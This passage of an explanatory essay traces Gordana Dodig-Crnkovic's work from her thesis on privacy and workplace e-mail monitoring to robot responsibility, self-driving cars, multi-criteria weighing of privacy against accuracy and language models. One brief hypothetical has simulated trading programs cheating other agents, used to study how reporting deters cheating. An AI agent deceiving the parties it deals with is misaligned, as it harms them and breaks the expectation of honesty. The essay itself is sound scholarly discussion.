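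Dodig-Crnkovic also borrowed the idea that engineering is an experiment on society with human subjects from an engineering ethics textbook. This idea supports informed consent better than the comparison with a doctor does, because researchers must get consent from everyone they experiment on, whoever pays for the experiment. She taught professional ethics at Mälardalen from 2001 to 2014, by her own account in *Research-Based Perspective in Teaching Ethics to Engineering Students* (2022).

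### Finding values in a system and building them in

Dodig-Crnkovic takes her methods for examining a system from other writers. Moor argued in 1985 that computers create "policy vacuums", where people can do something new and no rule covers whether they should. People often have to work out what kind of thing they are dealing with before they can write the rule.

Brey was concerned with practices that nobody had thought to question. In his disclosive ethics, philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists first examine a technology together to find the values hidden in it. Philosophers then develop the moral theory the case requires, and finally the researchers evaluate the technology. Paper D gives the example of cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. They seem to be a convenience because they let a site remember a visitor's preferences, but they also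 let companies track people's behaviour, and in 2006 companies commonly did so without visitors' knowledge.

Dodig-Crnkovic's approach to building better systems relies on Brian Whitworth and Aldo de Moor's idea of legitimacy by design. Laws and customs stop people from gaining at everyone else's expense, but they work poorly online, so designers should build accepted rules into the software. Whitworth and de Moor proposed that users have the right to block access to their personal data, to refuse to interact and to return an e-mail to its sender. Designers turn principles such as privacy and ownership into technical requirements, and they must also translate the program's logic back into statements the public can discuss. Dodig-Crnkovic and Horniak describe a Carnegie Mellon University project in which a service located people by means such as their calendars and wireless signals, but each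 user decided who could see their location and how precisely.

This method depends on knowing which rules people accept, and Dodig-Crnkovic is sometimes too willing to let companies define them. Her list of what users "have a right to expect" comes from a Microsoft white paper on trustworthy computing, and she calls it "good news" that business understands the social effects of its products. The list is sensible, but somebody outside a company still needs to check that it respects privacy as promised.

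### Monitoring staff e-mail

Paper E is about workplace surveillance. In 2006 Dodig-Crnkovic cited a 2002 figure that employers were monitoring a third of the Americans who worked online, and reported that several countries had laws permitting it. She expected monitoring to increase as laptops erased the boundary between work and private life.

Suppose a company installs software to stop confidential documents from leaking. The software scans all outgoing e-mail, keeps copies for two years and lets managers search them by name. One manager looks up an employee and finds a message to her doctor.

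If the company only has rules for paper, it has a policy vacuum. An employer may open business letters but not an employee's private ones, and a personal message sent from a work account resembles both. Someone doing a disclosive analysis would ask why the software can search by name. It doesn't need that feature to detect leaks, so a product sold for security is also a tool for watching individuals.

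The employee's right to her own space is fairly weak, since the company owns the mailbox. Her right to her own identity is stronger, because whom she tells about her health is for her to decide. The manager also broke the OECD's rule that data should be used only for its stated purpose, by using copies kept for security to find out about a person. Asking the employee for consent would not have solved everything, because the doctor never agreed to let the company read the reply.

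The case against secret monitoring has to rest on dignity and rights. Dodig-Crnkovic cites studies in which employees who knew they were monitored felt more depressed, tense and anxious than those who were unmonitored or unaware of it. Taken alone, this evidence favours secrecy, but secret monitoring also denies employees any chance to object, as the court does to Joseph K.

Legitimacy by design would change the software. It could scan messages automatically, delete the copies of those that pass, and have no search by name. Two people might have to approve opening a suspicious message, and the software could keep a record that the employee can see later.

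None of these methods gives a way to rank privacy against security when the two conflict, for example when the company has good reason to suspect a particular employee. Dodig-Crnkovic asks what to do when more privacy for some people means less security for others, but she gives no rule for deciding. She ends Paper E by recommending a "dialogical ethic", taken from the philosopher Daryl Koehn, in which the people concerned work out an answer through informed discussion, within the rule of law. She makes informed consent an absolute condition, which is hard to meet at work because an employee who wants to refuse may fear for her job.

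European law has since adopted much of what she asked for, and regulators have become more sceptical about consent. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to build data protection into their systems and, by default, to process only the data they need for each purpose. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board considers it unlikely that employees can consent freely, so employers generally need another legal basis.

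The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar case in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had dismissed an engineer after reading messages he sent from a work account, some of them to his fiancée and his brother. The court ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It told national courts to ask whether the employer gave notice in advance, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

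The EU's AI Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. Since February 2025 it has also prohibited AI that infers employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, not from the text of e-mails.

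## How much of the later work on robot and AI ethics was already in the thesis?

The thesis contains a few remarks on robots as moral agents, but no theory of robot moral agency. Dodig-Crnkovic says an artificial mind is possible in principle, which fits her view that natural minds already compute. She thinks "value-driven controllers" may come, and she wants ethics to cover intelligent agents, "both humans and robots". That phrase could mean that robots will have duties of their own, or only that people need rules for building and using them. Dodig-Crnkovic developed the first idea until about 2012 and has since moved towards the second.

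The thesis's list of future research in ethics names privacy, identity, surveillance and trustworthy computing, but not robot ethics. Dodig-Crnkovic followed that list for about two years. Her 2022 talk *Ethical Reflections on the Workforce for the Digital Transformation* lists ethics papers she wrote with students. The last one with "privacy" in its title dates from 2008, and the most common subject of the later ones is robots and self-driving cars.

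The omission is odd because she was already writing about the subject. *Professional Ethics in Computing and Intelligent Systems* (2006) appeared in the proceedings of a Scandinavian AI conference in October 2006, the same month her university lists for the thesis. She later cited this paper for the parallel between artificial intelligence and artificial morality, which became the central idea of her robot ethics. The later work therefore grew more out of what she wrote alongside the thesis than out of the thesis itself.

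By 2008 robot ethics was part of Dodig-Crnkovic's teaching. *Computing and Philosophy Global Course* (2008), which cites the thesis, describes a course that several European and American universities planned together. Its ethics topics include "Killer robots in North Korea, Iraq, and downtown", along with privacy, intellectual property and open-source software. She structures the description around three questions adapted from Kant. She answers "What should we do [with computing]?" by saying that the disciplines should talk to one another, and repeats the thesis's steps from data to information to knowledge. Ethics comes later, as one item on the syllabus. The course covers both the meaning of information and the ethics of computing, but leaves out the thesis's argument connecting them.

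### Responsibility as a job

In *Sharing Moral Responsibility with Robots* (2008), Dodig-Crnkovic and D. Persson treat responsibility as a way for society to regulate behaviour. They see reason to call a system "responsible" for a task if it performs the task intelligently, learns from experience and makes its own decisions. They are willing to call that responsibility moral if the task has moral consequences. In their view, responsibility comes in degrees, and the people around the machine remain responsible too.

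Nobody can predict every abnormal condition or test a system in every situation, so the producer only has to make sure that the system works properly in reasonably foreseeable circumstances. Other safety measures have to limit the harm from accidents that nobody foresaw.

Suppose a robot that brings care-home residents their pills gives a man his neighbour's heart medicine because the two have swapped beds. People do swap beds, so the designer should have made the robot check wristbands, and the manufacturer should have tested it with residents in the wrong places. The home's managers should have told staff what the robot relied on. A nurse who saw the swap should have reported it. The robot's job was to detect the mismatch, stop and call someone. After the accident each of them has something to change, which for the robot means new software. Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson call such connections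 "feedback loops". They think the loops will work only if engineers learn ethics and the public keeps debating what kind of society it wants.

This approach draws heavily on nuclear safety, which Dodig-Crnkovic had worked on before the thesis. When she later describes the barriers that prevent malfunctions and limit their effects, she cites her 1999 conference paper on a safety handbook for the Swedish nuclear company ABB Atom. In the thesis she had given a motive for this approach, since users who cannot check a system need some other reason to trust it, but there she asked only people to earn that trust.

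### What "ethical by design" means

Dodig-Crnkovic gave the fullest version of the argument with Baran Çürüklü, a colleague at Mälardalen. They had already written a two-page paper with Batu Akan, *Towards Industrial Robots with Human-like Moral Responsibilities* (2010). Çürüklü's group had built a robot that takes spoken instructions, answers aloud and monitors its surroundings with a camera above its gripper. At the time, factories kept most robots behind fences, which can't protect people who work next to a robot.

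In *Robots: Ethical by Design*, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü (2012) define artificial morality as the ability to do things that would require morality in a human, just as artificial intelligence is the ability to do things that would require intelligence in a human. By this definition, a robot can have artificial morality without feeling anything. How much morality a system needs depends on its job. A program that trades cars should not cheat its users to make a profit for someone else, while a robot that moves freely around a home has to cope with far more.

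The phrase "by design" recalls legitimacy by design, which the thesis recommended for privacy. Both methods build accepted norms into a system from the start. But Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü cite neither Whitworth and de Moor nor the thesis. Their model is "safety by design", the practice of removing hazards from a product or building while it is being designed. They also don't mention info-computationalism. They use "personal integrity", the thesis's preferred name for privacy, only once, in a remark about homes controlled by unseen computers.

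The paper discusses general requirements and contains no rules for a robot to follow or software to apply them. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü expect ethical robots to develop over many rounds of testing, because some behaviour emerges only in real situations. They want machines to behave like "ideal humans" rather than actual ones, just as people expect computers to calculate without human mistakes. The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect because people agree on what the right sum is, while a manager who wants to read staff e-mail and an employee who objects may each think an ideal human would take their side.

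### Can a machine be responsible?

Philosophers have traditionally discussed responsibility in terms of human agents whose actions have clear and direct consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. On this view, a responsible agent is someone who can deserve praise or blame. Critics therefore object that a machine has no intentions and that blame means nothing to it.

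On intentions, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü reply that people also infer one another's intentions from behaviour, and that a computer is easier to inspect than a brain. The second point could count against them, since anyone who inspects a lift that says "sorry for the delay" will find that it plays a recording and feels no regret.

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü suggest that engineers could make blame matter to a machine, perhaps through synthetic emotions. Their better reply is that blame is not the main purpose of responsibility. They point to High Reliability Organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents, for example in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. Staff report errors openly, and investigators ask what went wrong before they ask who did it. Only egregious behaviour leads to punishment. If reprogramming a robot makes it safe, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü think punishing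 it would achieve nothing more.

That is a good answer for an engineer who wants to prevent the next accident, but the family of the man who took the wrong pill may also want compensation and an apology. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü consider the view that punishment compensates for harm, and reply that in a complex system it is generally impossible to blame one person. But compensation doesn't require blame. European product liability law, for instance, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. The robot has no money and its apology would mean little, so for now all the responsibility falls on people.

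They credit the idea of responsibility as a role within a group to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and P. F. Strawson, whose work Dodig-Crnkovic had used for a different purpose in the thesis. But Strawson gives this idea little support when it is applied to robots. In "Freedom and Resentment" he argued that holding people responsible depends on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and he criticised philosophers who justified blame only by its usefulness in controlling behaviour. He thought that when we merely manage, treat or train someone, we have stopped holding them responsible. By that standard, reprogramming a robot is almost the opposite of holding it responsible.

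Many engineers worry, more practically, that people will use responsible robots as an excuse. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü insist that a robot's share of responsibility does not reduce anyone else's. They support a set of rules drafted by an international committee under the computer scientist Keith Miller, the first of which makes everyone who designs, develops or deploys a computing artefact responsible for its foreseeable effects. But then it is hard to see what the robot's share adds. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü say they mean responsibility for a set of tasks, one of nine senses of the word that the philosopher Michael Davis distinguishes. A smoke alarm is responsible for detecting smoke in much the same sense. They also expect a responsible agent to be able to assess the results of its actions, which rules out the alarm but probably not an autopilot. The word "moral" seems to describe the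 importance of the task more than any property of the machine.

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) contains a stronger objection, based on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that responsibility depends on a person's history. Suppose someone secretly replaces a woman's values while she sleeps. The next day she acts on the new values deliberately and with full self-control, but it seems wrong to hold her responsible, because she never had a chance to accept or reject them. According to the paper, a robot's history would undermine its responsibility even if the robot had every capacity that moral agency requires.

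Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü expected machines to become advanced enough that people would readily ascribe intentions to them. This doesn't answer the objection, because better abilities would not give a robot a different past. They could still say that regulating a robot's behaviour doesn't require it to be autonomous in Mele's sense, but that would defend their theory only as a theory of regulation. The thesis has the same problem with meaning, since a robot's goals come from its engineers.

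The pragmatic approach still has supporters. An abstract for a seminar at Oxford's Ethox Centre, about AI that helps doctors make decisions, proposes holding machines responsible by rethinking responsibility instead of looking for consciousness in them.

### Simulating a society of agents

Dodig-Crnkovic brought info-computationalism into robot ethics in a chapter on Floridi, *Floridi's Information Ethics as Macro-Ethics and Info-Computational Agent-Based Models* (2011). Floridi's information ethics describes a moral action as a pattern of information processing. She calls it a "macro-ethics" because it deals with whole networks of agents, not just one person's choices. In the thesis she had reported the debate over whether computer ethics needs its own theory, without settling it. In the chapter she proposed Floridi's theory as a candidate, calling it the only ethical theory that gives a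 framework for analysing a world built on information technology at its most basic level.

Her new tool was agent-based modelling, in which a researcher gives each simulated agent simple rules, lets the agents interact and watches what the group does. The agents can be anything from cells in a cellular automaton to robots and people.

For example, a researcher could simulate a hundred trading programs, make twenty of them cheat and let the honest ones report cheats to one another. Repeated runs would show how much reporting makes cheating unprofitable, which would help someone decide how to divide responsibility in a real market. But the researcher would have defined cheating before the simulation started, and the runs can't show that cheating is wrong. The method also doesn't need info-computationalism, since economists simulate markets this way without supposing that the universe computes.

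### From the robot back to its makers

Between 2018 and 2021 Dodig-Crnkovic wrote several papers on self-driving cars with her doctoral student Tobias Holstein, most of them also with the software engineer Patrizio Pelliccione. Public debate had concentrated on versions of the trolley problem, such as whether a car that cannot stop should hit five pedestrians or swerve into one. Their criticism of this focus is clear from two of the titles, "Avoiding the Intrinsic Unfairness of the Trolley Problem" (2018) and "Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars: Beyond the Trolley Problem" (2021).

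Self-driving cars act on uncertain information, whereas the trolley problem assumes that the outcome of each option is known. Their makers also take many of the decisions that matter long before any emergency, when they choose the sensors, decide how much testing is enough and settle what the car will record about its passengers. *Robots: Ethical by Design* was about machines of this kind, but this approach leaves the main ethical decisions to companies and regulators rather than to the car.

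*Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (2021) applies what its three authors learned from cars to other machines, including care robots, companions and chatbots. They want teams from several disciplines to assess each system in its context, and principles and regulations to change as the technology does. They describe people and machines together as a "learning ecology", which is close to the feedback loops of 2008.

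The closest idea in the thesis is Brey's disclosive ethics, which looks for values in technology that seems neutral. Dodig-Crnkovic had already returned to it with Gaetana Sapienza in *Ethical Aspects of Technology in the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2016). Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for comparing options that are good in different ways. Engineers with different priorities will choose different designs, and each design promotes its engineers' priorities wherever people use it. Dodig-Crnkovic and Sapienza found that these analyses had no explicit step for identifying ethical aspects, so they added one.

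She came closest to restating the thesis's link between its two halves in the 2022 talk, where a diagram shows the word "values" surrounding the path from data to information to knowledge. She took the idea from the philosopher Nancy Tuana, who holds that values guide both action and knowledge. For instance, researchers rely on values when they choose a topic or decide how much evidence is enough.

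This is easier to defend than the thesis's argument from goals to ethics, because it starts with choices that researchers plainly make. It also shows what was wrong with the earlier argument, since someone can have values without having ethical ones. Dodig-Crnkovic now lists ethical values as one type among several, alongside aesthetic values such as elegance, epistemic values such as predictive power, and economic values.

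### Weighing privacy against accuracy

Her latest work on AI ethics is with Fei Sun and Damir Isovic of Mälardalen. They published a short paper, *Axiology and the Evolution of Ethics in the Age of AI* (2025), and then a longer version, *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026). Sun wrote the first drafts, and Dodig-Crnkovic helped conceive and revise the papers.

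The longer paper sorts values into three kinds. Dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy are intrinsic values, which people should respect for their own sake. Accuracy and efficiency are instrumental values, which matter as means to something else. Trust and accountability are relational values, which arise between people, institutions and systems. To compare options, the people concerned weight each value, score each option on each value, multiply the scores by the weights and add up the results.

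In an invented example, a hospital has to choose between two diagnostic systems, scored on a scale from 1 to 4. System A uses a lot of patient data and gets 4 for accuracy but 2 for both privacy and fairness. System B uses less data and gets 3 for accuracy and 4 for both privacy and fairness.

| Setting | Weight on accuracy | Weight on privacy and on fairness | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
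| Emergency department | 0.70 | 0.15 each | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Routine outpatient clinic | 0.50 | 0.25 each | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Children's clinic | 0.40 | 0.30 each | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Community health; care of the elderly | 0.30 | 0.35 each | 2.6 | 3.7 |

If accuracy has weight w and privacy and fairness share the rest, system A scores 2 + 2w and system B scores 4 − w, so A scores higher only when w is above two-thirds. A hospital that prefers A must be willing to say in public that accuracy matters more than twice as much as privacy and fairness together.

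The thesis had no method for comparing privacy with a competing value, so this is a real addition. But Sun, Isovic and Dodig-Crnkovic admit that no neutral rule determines the right weights, so people who disagreed about privacy will still disagree about how much weight to give it.

The treatment of privacy is also inconsistent. As an intrinsic value, privacy is supposed to limit what a hospital may do before anyone adds up scores, but the formula requires only that its weight be above zero, so even 0.01 would be enough. A minimum score would protect patients better. The 2026 paper allows for one, but the hospital example doesn't set one. A minimum of 3 for privacy would rule out System A, even in the emergency department.

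Much of this was already in the thesis, including the appeal to Kant, the importance of trust and the wish to give affected people a say. Neither paper cites the thesis. The idea of a moral machine is gone, and the authors describe their method as a support for human deliberation, which they contrast in the 2025 version with "automating moral judgment". In 2012 Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü had taken functional morality from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. The 2026 paper cites the same book in a sentence on how computational approaches to ethics struggle with plural values and varied contexts.

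### Language models and living minds

Dodig-Crnkovic has also continued the theoretical half of the thesis. Mälardalen University's list of her publications includes "How GPT Realizes Leibniz's Dream and Passes the Turing Test without Being Conscious" (2023). The title's claim agrees with her robot ethics, in which a machine could behave intelligently, and even morally, without an inner life.

Language models are a harder case for the thesis's theory of meaning. Like the mouse that watches the cat, a language model makes predictions that can turn out wrong, and its training corrects them, but the model has nothing like the mouse's life at stake. A model that works as an agent, with a task to complete and tools to use, is closer to the mouse, though its task comes from somebody else.

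Most of her recent titles are about living things. The university's newer list includes "Sensing, Feeling, and Origins of Cognition" (November 2025) and "De-anthropomorphizing the mind" (January 2026), whose subtitle describes life as a "cognitive spectrum". This focus continues her interest in Maturana and Varela from the thesis. A chapter from December 2025 still has "info-computation" in its title, but the idea is absent from the AI governance paper she published with Sun and Isovic six months later.
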